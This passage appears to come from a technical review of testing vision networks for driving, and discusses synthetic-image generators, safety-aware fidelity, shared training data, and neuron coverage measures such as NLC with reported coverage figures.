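The generator usually mattered much more than its settings. For FCOS, even the worst CARLA setting produced far fewer inconsistencies than the best setting for either alternative. But for SSD300, the CARLA and edge versions did about equally well, so a tester has to repeat the comparison for each network. The benefit of adjusting the settings is uncertain, because Cheng and colleagues chose and evaluated them on the same 90 pictures.

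They also tried the text-to-image system DALL-E 3, using written descriptions of the real scenes. They found it hard to control the number and position of the cars, so they could no longer compare the pictures object by object and instead compared the share of nearby objects that the detector missed.

Safety-aware fidelity is most useful for finding faults. If a synthetic image has this property and the network misses a nearby pedestrian in it, at least one real image of the same scenario causes the same mistake. The definition does not support the strong safety guarantee that Cheng and colleagues hope a lack of failures on synthetic images can provide. When the network answers correctly, the definition requires only one real image with the same result, so the network could fail on all the others.

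### When the generator and the network share training data

Testers often train the generator on the same images as the network under test, since these are readily available and belong to the right domain. Such a generator can fill a gap in the test set if the training set contains suitable images, but it is much less likely to fill a gap in the training set.

The generator may also produce too few rare images. Suppose a neuron responds to snow, and 5 of 10,000 training images show snow. Even a generator that reproduces these proportions produces only one snow image in 2,000 on average, so the tester needs about 6,000 images for a 95% chance of getting at least one. A generator with mode collapse may never produce one, and the neuron then stays under-covered because the generated images lack snow, as the test set does.

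High coverage can also be misleading because neurons learn their features from the training images. A feature missing from those images may have no neuron that responds to it. For example, a network trained only on daytime scenes may have no neuron for the glare of headlights, so daytime test images could activate every neuron without testing the network at night. Goldman and Tsotsos warn that high coverage may just mean that the test set shares the training set's biases.

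Training the generator on pictures from another source reduces this risk. A large text-to-image model, for instance, has learned from many more kinds of scene than a typical driving dataset contains. But its images may differ from the actual camera's in style and detail, so it is more important to compare them with real images. If the network fails on a generated image, the tester must find out whether the unfamiliar scene or the unfamiliar style caused the failure.

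A tester might also try to judge the generator by measuring coverage of its own neurons. Yuan and colleagues did this with BigGAN while testing their layer-wise measure, NLC. Measures such as neuron boundary coverage need each neuron's output range on the training inputs, but a GAN's training inputs are random latent vectors, of which there are infinitely many. Yuan and colleagues used a large random sample instead, and got erratic results. On the ImageNet version, strong neuron activation coverage was lower for the full set of latent vectors (0.03%) than for a set with only half the classes (0.64%).

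Measures that don't need a training range gave more regular results. The full set for the CIFAR-10 version had 32,000 latent vectors, spread evenly over the ten classes:

| Latent vectors | Neuron coverage, t = 0.25 | Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 99.97% | 86.66% | 1,052 |
| Half the vectors in each class | 99.97% | 84.88% | 776 |
| A tenth of the vectors in each class | 99.95% | 79.70% | 654 |
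| Only half the classes | 99.97% | 82.85% | 281 |
| Only one class | 99.95% | 76.90% | 179 |

Yuan and colleagues assumed that losing classes reduces variety more than losing images within each class, so they expected the values to fall from row to row. Only the NLC values fell this way at both scales, for both this generator and the ImageNet one.

In the last row, images of a single class activate 99.95% of the generator's neurons at a threshold of 0.25, so high coverage of the generator does not show that it can produce every kind of image the network will receive. NLC separates the rows much better, but it has no maximum. It can be used to compare how varied two sets of latent vectors are for the same generator, but not to find what that generator is unable to produce.
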